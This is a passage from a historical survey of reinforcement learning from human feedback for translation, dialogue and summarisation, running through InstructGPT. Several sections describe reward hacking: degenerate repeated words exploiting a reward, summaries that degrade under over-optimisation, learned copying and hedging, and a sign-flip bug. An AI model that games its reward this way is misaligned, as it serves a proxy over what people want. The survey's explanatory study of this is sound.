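By 2017 neural networks had become the usual way to build translation systems. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied both kinds of feedback to a recurrent network, which reads and writes one word at a time. The network had a single layer of 800 units and ran on one graphics card. They first trained it on parliamentary debates in the ordinary way, then adapted it with simulated judgments. This raised its score by up to 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks, the latter after about 740,000 judgments.

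Part of the gain, about one BLEU point in the experiments, came from subtracting the average of earlier scores from each new one. In the example with A and B, the average loss is 0.5, so subtracting it leaves 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. The weights then move by (−0.15, 0.15) whichever translation the system draws.

Learning from comparisons took far fewer rounds than learning from single judgments but improved the network much less. Comparisons gained at most 1.79 points on news commentary, more than the 0.6 points they had gained in the linear systems, and made no significant difference on TED talks. A network that chooses every word with reversed preferences writes text that is neither fluent nor related to the source, so the researchers reversed the preference for only one randomly chosen word. The two translations were then often almost the same, which may be why comparisons improved the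 network so little.

The group also measured how much the network forgot when adapted to news. After retraining on reference translations, it lost more than four BLEU points on parliamentary text, while the best system trained on judgments lost only about two. OpenAI later used its KL penalty partly to deal with a related problem.

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) describes a competition in which teams built translation systems that learned from feedback. An online service sent out product descriptions and returned feedback on the translations. Feedback in this field was still simulated, and it was usually the same score that researchers then used to evaluate the system.

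At the University of Maryland, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, made the judge more like a person. They distorted the program's scores in ways that imitate human raters:

- To imitate star ratings, they rounded the scores to a few levels.
- To imitate disagreement, they added random variation, matched to a set of 7,200 sentences that several crowd workers had each rated. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one worker.
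- To imitate harsh or generous raters, they raised each score to a power. With the harshest setting, a score of 0.3 became 0.008.

Their system had two recurrent networks with 500 units in each layer. One translated, and the other, a critic, predicted the score that a half-finished translation would eventually get. The algorithm subtracted this prediction from the actual score, much as the Heidelberg group subtracted the average. Every translation still needed its own rating, about 167,000 for one pass through the German data, so the critic was not a reward model.

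With undistorted scores, one pass raised the quality of the German translations by 2.82 points and of the Chinese ones by 1.08 on the sentences used for feedback. Adding as much random variation as real raters show reduced these gains by about 30 percent. Even with only two possible scores, the system improved by at least a point. The gains on new text were smaller, at 1.82 and 0.86 points. More than 95 percent of the feedback sentences had already appeared in supervised training, so the larger figures mostly show that the system could correct its own earlier output.

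Nguyen and colleagues published this in July 2017, a month after the OpenAI–DeepMind paper. Their abstract calls translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback", so the phrase was in use at a university about four years before the company papers from which Kaufmann and colleagues date the name.

### Ratings from eBay's customers

In 2018 the Heidelberg researchers replaced the program with people, and their first attempt mostly failed. Kreutzer did the work during an internship at eBay, where customers in Spain could rate machine translations of English product titles from one to five stars. The researchers had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had an average of five stars.

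Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their average ratings did not correlate with the customers'. The customers may have been rating the product, its photo or the whole shopping experience. Many titles were also strings of keywords, which even experts find hard to judge.

The researchers trained a network, in effect a reward model, to predict the stars, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the real ratings. When the same kind of network learned to predict a program's scores, the correlation was 0.88. None of the methods for learning from the stars significantly improved translation.

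Clicks worked better. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers scored the title by how well its words matched the search. If someone searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that used "cerradura" for lock, the title scored 0.5 because it contained only one of the two words. With about 164,000 clicks, the system improved both on BLEU and on matching customers' words. The reward was a formula applied to human behaviour, so no reward model was necessary. Kreutzer and colleagues were surprised by how hard it was to beat the much simpler approach of keeping the translations with good feedback and training on them as if they were references.

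### Sixteen raters and fourteen

The failure with stars led the group to ask how to collect reliable feedback. In their next study, also from 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues recruited university students who were fluent in German and English. Sixteen of them rated 800 translations of TED talks on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs. The students saw some items twice, so the researchers could measure how far each person agreed with themselves as well as with others. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

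| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for each rater's habits | 0.28 | not possible |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |

The adjustment puts harsh and generous raters on one scale, and there is no equivalent adjustment for comparisons. The students were more consistent with themselves when comparing translations than when rating them, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. They found comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 against 4.8 for rating on a scale where 10 is very easy. They found it hard to choose between two translations that were similar or equally bad.

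Christiano and colleagues had not reported this kind of measurement when they chose comparisons over scores in 2017. It does not contradict them, since their labellers judged video clips rather than translations, but it shows that comparisons aren't always better. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer and colleagues complained in 2020 that the reliability of pairwise judgments in the work from OpenAI and DeepMind was still untested. That was too harsh on OpenAI's summarisation paper of the same year, which reported how often its labellers agreed with its researchers.

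The Heidelberg group then trained two reward estimators on the students' answers. Each was a neural network that read a source sentence and its translation. One learned to predict the five-point ratings. The other used the Bradley–Terry formula, in the same form as Christiano and colleagues, to learn from the comparisons. Since 800 translations are very few for a neural network, four-fifths of the training examples came from a separate set of 90,000 translations that a program had scored.

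The researchers tested the estimators by comparing their predictions with the number of edits that each of 1,314 new translations needed to match its reference. Better translations need fewer edits, so a perfect estimator would have a correlation of −1. The correlations were weak, at −0.22 for the estimator trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. The comparisons may have been at a disadvantage because there were only 400 pairs.

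Finally, the group used RL to train a translation network with 1,024 units per layer, which had already learned from 5.9 million pairs of sentences:

| Training after the initial stage | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Directly on the 800 rated translations | 27.5 |
| RL with the estimator trained on comparisons | 27.8 |
| RL with the estimator trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| RL with unlimited scores from a program | 32.5 |

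The estimator more than doubled the benefit of the same ratings because it could score any number of new translations, whereas the direct method learned only from the 800 that the students had seen. The reward model in RLHF relies on the same reasoning. The group also kept the network close to its most probable translations during training, because the estimator was unreliable on text unlike its own training data. OpenAI's KL penalty does this more systematically.

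The procedure still differed from the 2017 loop in that the students gave all their judgments before RL started, and nobody judged the new system's output during training. Christiano and colleagues had found that this hurt performance most in their experiments, but the Heidelberg network was already competent when RL started and did not change much. The gain of 1.1 BLEU points is statistically significant, but the researchers did not ask people whether they preferred the new translations.

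### Dialogue and language games

Dialogue researchers used people's judgments in training earlier. A dialogue system, such as one that helps callers find a restaurant, has a policy that chooses its next action, such as asking a question or making an offer. The designer needs a reward for successful conversations, but often can't tell what the caller wanted.

In 2012, Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT turned ratings of recorded dialogues into pairwise preferences and inferred a reward function from them. Their work complicates the claim that universities were the first to work on this problem.

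Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, came closest to the whole loop. The Cambridge group trained the policy and a reward model at the same time, on conversations with real users. The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The system asked the user for feedback only when the model was uncertain about a conversation, and otherwise used the model's prediction as the reward. A neural network trained without labels summarised each conversation for the reward model, so nobody had to design the features. The group reported that this greatly reduced the feedback needed and made the system less sensitive to mistaken feedback.

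In May 2016, a year before the OpenAI–DeepMind paper, this work combined human feedback, a learned reward, reinforcement learning and a method for choosing when to ask for feedback. But its policy learned a much simpler task than writing, because it chose among types of dialogue move and did not produce sentences word by word. Users also judged whether a conversation succeeded, which is easier to define than the quality of a piece of text.

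In 2016, Sida Wang, Percy Liang and Christopher Manning at Stanford introduced SHRDLURN, a game in which a person rearranges coloured blocks by giving instructions to a computer that starts with no knowledge of language. The computer lists possible meanings for each instruction, and the player picks the right one. A hundred people played, and some invented their own languages. The computer learned from the players' choices as it went, but each choice showed it the correct answer, which bandit feedback never does. The researchers trained no reward model and used no RL, so the game is a precedent for learning language from people's choices but not for RLHF.

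### Learning to summarise

At Darmstadt, where Wirth and Fürnkranz had developed preference-based RL for control tasks, Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych applied similar ideas to text in 2018. Their method, APRIL, has the same name as Akrour's 2012 algorithm. It builds summaries by selecting sentences from the source documents. A user picks the better summary from each of a series of pairs, which are chosen to speed up learning. APRIL then fits a ranking of possible summaries to the user's choices and uses that ranking as the reward for RL. They tested it with simulated users and, on a smaller scale, with real ones.

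The next Darmstadt project came closer than any other university work to the labs' method for language. Most RL systems for summarisation used the ROUGE score as their reward, which counts how many word sequences a summary shares with a reference. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, collected for an earlier study in which five crowd workers rated each summary. The correlation was below 0.3, and people did not consider more than half of the summaries with high ROUGE scores to be good. Training an RL system to maximise ROUGE would therefore not reliably teach it to write summaries that people think are good.

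Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on the ratings instead. They built it on BERT-Large, a Google language model with about 340 million parameters. They had too little data to retrain BERT, so they kept it fixed and added a small network that turned BERT's output for an article and a summary into a score. They compared training this network to predict the ratings themselves with training it to predict which summary in each pair had the higher rating, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Each article had five summaries, which gave ten pairs. Learning from pairs worked slightly better, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.49. This is the opposite of the Heidelberg result, but here the pairs were derived from the ratings, so both versions learned from the same human judgments.

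They then used the reward model to train two summarisers, and asked people to judge the results:

- One summariser selected whole sentences. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two strong earlier systems. It had the top rating for 70 percent of the articles.
- The other selected sentences and then rephrased them. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles at 2.20, against 1.75 for the same system trained on ROUGE, and the new version did better on 75 percent of the articles.

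Both systems scored lower on ROUGE than their rivals, as one would expect if the reward had captured something that ROUGE misses. The human evaluation is small, but it is the right kind of test, and the Heidelberg study had no human evaluation.

The learned reward was also not enough on its own. The researchers gave the first summariser a bonus of 0.5 for each of an article's opening three sentences that it selected, and stopped the second at 1.2 times the length of the reference summary. RL trained only the part of each system that selected sentences. In the system that rephrased, the part that wrote the new sentences was trained by ordinary supervised learning, and it still made errors. In one article, the boxer Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent Mayweather was late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

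### Who was first, and at what

| Work | Who gave the feedback | Reward model | What the feedback trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012 | People, by rating dialogues | Yes | Dialogue policy |
| Sokolov and colleagues, 2015 | A program | No | 15 weights |
| Su and colleagues, 2016 | Users | Yes, a Gaussian process | Dialogue policy |
| Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016 | 100 players | No | Model that interprets instructions |
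| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017 | A program | No | Translation network, 800 units |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | A program with human-like noise | No, only a critic | Translation network, 500 units |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 (eBay) | Customers | Tried on the star ratings, without success | Translation network |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 (students) | 30 students | Yes, a small neural network | Translation network, 1,024 units |
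| Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018 | A program and a few users | Yes, a learned ranking | Sentence selector |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Crowd workers | Yes, on top of BERT-Large | Sentence selectors |

University researchers trained language systems on human feedback before the labs did. They did so for dialogue in 2016, before even the 2017 experiments with games and robots, and for systems that write text in 2018, more than a year before OpenAI's first paper on training language models this way. The Heidelberg papers of 2015 to 2017 are weaker evidence because none of their feedback came from people, though they often make the field look furthest ahead.

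The labs also influenced university research. By 2018 the Heidelberg group was using the lab paper's version of the Bradley–Terry loss, so its reward estimator was not entirely its own invention. Böhm's paper and OpenAI's paper by Ziegler and colleagues both appeared in September 2019, so neither could have shaped the other's experiments.

None of these projects used RL to train a large pretrained language model to write, and Böhm's group used such a model only to judge text. The Heidelberg translation network could improve only to a limited extent on 800 judgments, and Kreutzer and colleagues ended their 2018 study by pointing to the potential of larger applications.

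## What the labs added for language models, from 2019 to InstructGPT

OpenAI published its first paper on training a language model with human comparisons in September 2019, followed by papers on summarising Reddit posts in 2020 and on following instructions in 2022. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, co-wrote all three. The method changed a good deal between its use on simulated robots and its use in a commercial product.

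### An answer as a single action

In OpenAI's set-up, a language model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets one score, and then the episode ends, whereas a robot keeps acting in new situations that result from its earlier actions. The InstructGPT researchers call this a bandit environment, because the model makes one choice per prompt and gets one reward for it. The Heidelberg translation group had described its own set-up in much the same way in 2016. The model still writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the RL algorithm treats each token as a step, but the reward arrives only at the last one.

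Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes a difficulty of the 2017 experiments, where two clips could start from different situations. The reward model also scores the finished answer, so it doesn't have to work out which parts made the difference, as it did with clips. Instead, a separate network, the value function, predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. This lets the algorithm tell whether the latest tokens made the answer better or worse.

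The 2017 agents began by acting at random, which would not work for text. In one of the 2019 tasks the model wrote 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there were about 10¹¹³ possible outputs, nearly all of them nonsense. OpenAI therefore started from a pretrained model that could already predict the next token in a large collection of web pages. This model was the first policy, and RL only had to make some of its fluent answers more likely than others. The reward model also began as a copy of a language model, with a new last layer that gives a single score, because a network already trained on text needs far fewer comparisons to learn what people like.

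### Why a high score is not enough

Given enough training, a policy will find text that the reward model wrongly rates highly. OpenAI's defence is to subtract a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π0(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives y, and π0(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would give it. β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the KL divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty.

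Suppose the model has to continue a story cheerfully in 24 tokens. A plain continuation, in which a character laughs and takes a friend's hand, scores 2. The model is now 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was, and ln 20 is 3.0. An odd continuation that repeats words like "easily" and "instantly" scores 8. The model now writes it half the time, but the starting model would have given each token a chance of only about 1 in 400, so the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the whole continuation is about 143.

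| | Plain continuation | Odd continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the reward model | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Logarithm of the probability ratio | 3.0 | 143 |
| Reward with β = 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Reward with β = 0.01 | 1.97 | 6.6 |
| Reward with β = 0.1 | 1.7 | −6.3 |

The odd continuation wins if β is 0 or 0.01 and loses badly if β is 0.1. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports a real case like this, from a test that left out the penalty and used a program that rates how positive a text is as the reward. The model answered every prompt with the same string of words, including "easily easily easily", and the program gave it a score of about 8, which means a 99.97 percent probability that the text was positive. Adding a bonus for varied output did not help.

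For a given reward model and β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, an extra 0.1 of score makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. A smaller β makes the policy follow the score more closely, including its mistakes.

The penalty also keeps the model's answers varied and similar to the text the reward model was trained on. In the story tasks, it was also part of the goal, because the judges looked only at style and OpenAI relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

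### Where the penalty came from

OpenAI credits the penalty to Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, who had taken it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a "prior policy". *Sequence Tutor* (2016), by Jaques, Gu and others, applied this to models that generate sequences. They treated a trained sequence model as the prior and maximised

average reward / c − KL divergence from the prior

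Multiplying this by c gives OpenAI's objective, with c in place of β. The rewards in the earlier work came from the rules of music theory, and no person gave feedback.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, moved closer to RLHF, though they had no reward model trained on comparisons. They trained a chatbot on a fixed collection of conversations with people, from which they could compute several rewards afterwards, and then tested it in live conversations. Staying close to the prior matters even more in this setting, because an agent that learns from a fixed collection can't try things out and discover that they fail.

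The 2019 paper came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The earlier one was a collaboration between Google Brain and several universities, including MIT and Cambridge. Universities therefore share the credit for the penalty with Google Brain, though a different lab made it famous.

### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

Ziegler's team used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. Workers hired through the data company Scale AI saw four outputs for each prompt and picked the best. Showing four outputs instead of two let them compare more outputs for each prompt they read. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two items to four. If the reward model scores the outputs 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, it predicts that a worker will choose the first with a probability of 0.48, compared with 0.25 if all the scores were equal.

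Two of the four tasks were to continue an excerpt from a book, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. People preferred the text of a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the starting model's for 88 percent of the excerpts on the first task and 86 percent on the second. On the first task, they also preferred its text to that of a model trained on a program's ratings of how positive the text was, in 77 percent of cases. Training on 20,000 choices brought no further gain.

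The other tasks, summarising news articles and Reddit posts, used 60,000 choices each. The model mostly learned to copy, taking 98 percent of its sentences whole from the source on news and 71 percent on Reddit. Workers preferred its summaries to those written by people for 84 percent of the news articles and 96 percent of the Reddit posts, but they slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences, to the model's summaries.

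Copying helps keep summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 news and 30 Reddit summaries from each model. The copying model was accurate in 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones, while a model trained in the ordinary way on human-written summaries was accurate in only 19 and 8. The copying model had learned what the workers rewarded, though this was not quite what the researchers wanted. The instructions told workers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the researchers suspected that some workers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

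The judges often disagreed. When choosing among four outputs, the researchers picked the same one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice. They agreed with Scale's workers only about 40 percent of the time. (The paper's main text and appendix give slightly different figures.) In an earlier version, workers had rated outputs from 1 to 10, but good workers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's output changed. This is some practical evidence for asking people to compare outputs rather than rate them.

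Ziegler and colleagues ran data collection, reward-model training and RL at the same time, as in 2017, and retrained the reward model 19 times. On summaries, this beat collecting all the choices in advance in about 65 percent of cases, but it made no difference on the story tasks. Running everything at once was also hard to manage, because a bug in any part could stop the whole process, and by the time the team identified a careless worker, the reward model had often already learned from their answers. The team proposed collecting answers in batches instead and freezing the reward model during RL.

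The penalty can keep a model's text fluent, but it can't stop the model from pursuing the wrong goal, as one bug showed. The bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model stayed fluent while seeking the lowest score. The instructions told workers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned overnight to write only such text, whatever the prompt.

### Labellers who learned the task

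In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues set out to fix problems with how people judged the models' summaries. They used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, and GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They collected human comparisons in batches, and trained each model on the Reddit users' summaries before starting RL.

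The researchers recruited labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, trained them, and paid them by the hour. In some practice comparisons, the researchers immediately told labellers which summary they had chosen and why. They kept labellers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each seemed to mean without having read the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers.

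On pairs of summaries that several researchers had also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 percent. Across all the training data, labellers agreed with researchers about 73 percent of the time, ranging from 65 percent for the least skilled labellers on the hardest pairs to 85 percent for the best on the easiest.

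The policy trained on this feedback had only 1.3 billion parameters, but labellers preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time. Summaries from a model ten times that size, trained only on the users' summaries, were preferred 43 percent of the time. For a larger RLHF model, the figure was about 65 percent after a correction for its longer summaries. Beating a Reddit user's hasty summary is a modest standard, but that does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of training. The small model learned from about 65,000 comparisons, which took thousands of hours to collect. Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to put the same effort into collecting good example summaries, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from RLHF and how much from the extra human work.

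They also tested what happens when a policy is optimised more and more strongly against a reward model. They trained a series of policies on an earlier version of the reward model, with the penalty ranging from strong to weak, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with those written by Reddit users. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the predictions and the labellers' preferences were negatively correlated, so a higher score meant a worse summary.

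The policies the team adopted had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) from their starting points. At 250 nats, the model summarised a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by question marks, swearing and pleas for help. Its summaries of other posts used the same odd words. Each summary still gave the rough gist of its post, so the reward model had learned something about summaries, but it was reliable only on text like the examples it had seen. The frozen reward model in the 2018 Atari experiment had failed in the same way. When the team optimised for ROUGE instead, the word-overlap measure that Darmstadt had criticised, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

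### Forty labellers and three datasets

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same procedure to whatever people asked a language model to do. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the rough pass mark for both tasks was 75 percent agreement with the researchers' own judgments. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which needed an average score of about 6 out of 7, and listed the groups and topics for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

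Most of the prompts came from people trying out early InstructGPT models on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI notified them that it might use their data for training. It took at most 200 prompts per user and left out data from customers' finished products. About 46 percent of these prompts were requests for a piece of writing, 12 percent were open questions and 11 percent were requests for ideas. The labellers wrote the first prompts themselves, because few GPT-3 users were writing instructions at the time.

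| Training stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first total overstates the variety of the data, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by changing the sample answers that came with it. The second understates the number of comparisons. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so 33,207 rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

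### Three stages of training

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce the labellers' example answers, going through them 16 times. After one pass the model was already overfitting by the usual measure, but further passes still improved its answers in the eyes of both the reward model and people.
2. **Reward model.** A copy of the SFT model learned to score answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss on every pair in a ranking. If the pairs were shuffled together, the model saw the same answer in many separate updates and overfitted, so the researchers processed all the answers to one prompt at once. They used only a 6-billion-parameter reward model, even for the largest policy, because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.
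3. **Reinforcement learning.** Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trained the SFT model to raise the reward model's score, minus the KL penalty. PPO has the model answer a batch of prompts, makes the tokens that led to better scores than expected more likely, and limits how far one batch can change the probabilities.

The researchers could have repeated the second and third stages by asking labellers to compare answers from the new policy. In practice most comparisons were between answers from SFT models, and only some used answers from PPO models. This moved OpenAI away from the constant feedback of 2017 and closer to the Heidelberg procedure of 2018. Like the Heidelberg group, OpenAI started from a model that was already competent.

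The RL made the model worse at some things GPT-3 had done well, including answering questions about a passage and translating from French. The researchers' remedy was to mix in some of the original pretraining, which they called PPO-ptx. The full objective, averaged over prompts and texts, is

r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) + γ · ln π(z)

where z is a piece of ordinary text from the pretraining data and γ sets how much it counts. The last term rewards the model for still predicting such text well. It reduced the losses on every dataset, though not to zero. Raising β instead lowered the reward a good deal and never fully repaired the damage. Unless stated otherwise, "InstructGPT" means the version with this extra term.

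### A small model against a large one

The best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers compared the two indirectly, by counting how often each model's answers beat those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They also compared InstructGPT and GPT-3 directly, with both models at 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 received a carefully written prompt with examples.

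The prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, since people had written most of them for its earlier versions, but the researchers got much the same result with prompts written for GPT-3. They also tested whether the model had merely learned the tastes of its 40 labellers. New labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the labellers in their training data.

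The training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. The new labellers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3 percent, so it isn't clear that screening made the judgments more consistent. The test was mainly meant to find people who would notice harmful text.

On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 41 percent. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but was no better without that instruction. It also showed no improvement on two tests of bias.

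Fine-tuning the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days for the SFT and RL stages together, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues give these figures for the final runs, excluding the experiments along the way. They concluded that, for their customers' requests, improving existing models this way was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

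### The limits OpenAI stated

The researchers write that they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, and they decline to call these "human values". The labellers mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia and spoke English, and three-quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions, and customers supplied the prompts. OpenAI had chosen most of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees' contacts. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons, which hides disagreements between labellers.

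Labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The model therefore did what it was asked in most cases, even when that could do harm, which the researchers considered perhaps its greatest limitation. For example, when the prompt asked for the most biased text possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

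InstructGPT also made simple mistakes. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. The researchers suspect it hedged because their instructions told labellers to reward humility. The reward model would then have learned to score hedging highly, much as the 2019 reward model had learned to score copying highly.

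Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, was working on a similar assistant at the same time. In 2021 Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, which the InstructGPT paper adopted in a similar form. They also found that learning from ranked answers worked better than imitating good ones and gained more from larger models. In April 2022 Bai and colleagues added RL. Their crowd workers held conversations with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they looked for the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke harmful ones. Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy on fresh comparisons about once a week, which kept more of the 2017 loop than InstructGPT did. It also released much of the data.

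### What was new and what was not

| Part of the method | Earlier work at universities | What OpenAI added by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for text, then RL | Translation at Heidelberg (2018), summaries at Darmstadt (2019) | A large pretrained model as the policy, writing the whole answer |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | Music and dialogue, by MIT and its partners (2016 and 2019) | Its use together with a reward model learned from comparisons |
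| Judges | Students, crowd workers and eBay customers | A team that the researchers trained and supervised throughout |
| Tasks | One at a time, such as translating talks | Thousands of customers' requests of every kind |
| Use | Trials with users, such as Cambridge's dialogue system | A product that customers were already using |

The combination in the first row already existed, on a small scale, when Ziegler's team published. OpenAI showed that it still worked when the policy was a general language model, and that it worked better as the models grew. This wasn't obvious in advance, since the Heidelberg experiments had gained about one BLEU point and OpenAI's own first summariser had learned to copy from the source text.

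It is unclear how much the trained labellers contributed, because between 2019 and 2020 OpenAI also began collecting labels in batches, started from a model that had learned from example summaries, and used much larger models. Starting from that model probably reduced the copying. In 2019, the team had also trained a version that learned from example summaries before RL, and it copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time on Reddit and 30 percent on news. The workers still preferred the version that copied more, so the method also needed better judging to reward anything other than copying.

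There is better evidence for the customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78 and 79 percent of the time, and even the SFT model, trained on fewer than 13,000 example answers, did slightly better than the FLAN and T0 models. The collections consisted largely of tasks that a program can mark, whereas most customers wanted open-ended writing. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model about 73 percent of the time, so the reward model and RL added a good deal beyond the choice of prompts. As in 2020, part of that gain may reflect more human work, because the SFT model never learned from the 33,207 rankings.

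A well-funded university group could have hired 40 contractors and paid for the RL on a smaller model. But it could not have fine-tuned GPT-3, because OpenAI did not release the model's parameters. The group also had no customers sending it requests.

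## Did the ideas travel? Citations, acknowledgements and careers

Even if a university group published a method first, the labs may not have learned it there. The best public evidence is whom the lab researchers cited, what they said they had borrowed and whom they thanked. Christiano and colleagues gave universities a good deal of credit in their 2017 paper. Ouyang and colleagues did not cite any of the early work on preferences in the 2022 InstructGPT paper, although Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both papers.

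### Four reference lists

The table shows how many papers from each line of research appear in the reference lists of the 2017 paper and OpenAI's three main papers on language models.

| Line of research | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based RL and related work in Orsay and Germany | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
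| Comparisons of clips at Oregon State | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live trainers (TAMER, COACH, the prosthetic arm) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking search results | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Dueling bandits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Translation and related tasks at Heidelberg and Maryland | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Summarisation at Darmstadt | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Jaques's work on staying close to a starting model | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
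| Other dialogue and language games, some from companies | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 45 references in the 2017 paper, 21 are about learning from people's judgments, a generous share for a paper whose main claim was about scale. Besides the work in the table, these 21 include a paper on inferring a reward from scores and four on using human preferences outside RL, for example to evolve pictures or Super Mario players.

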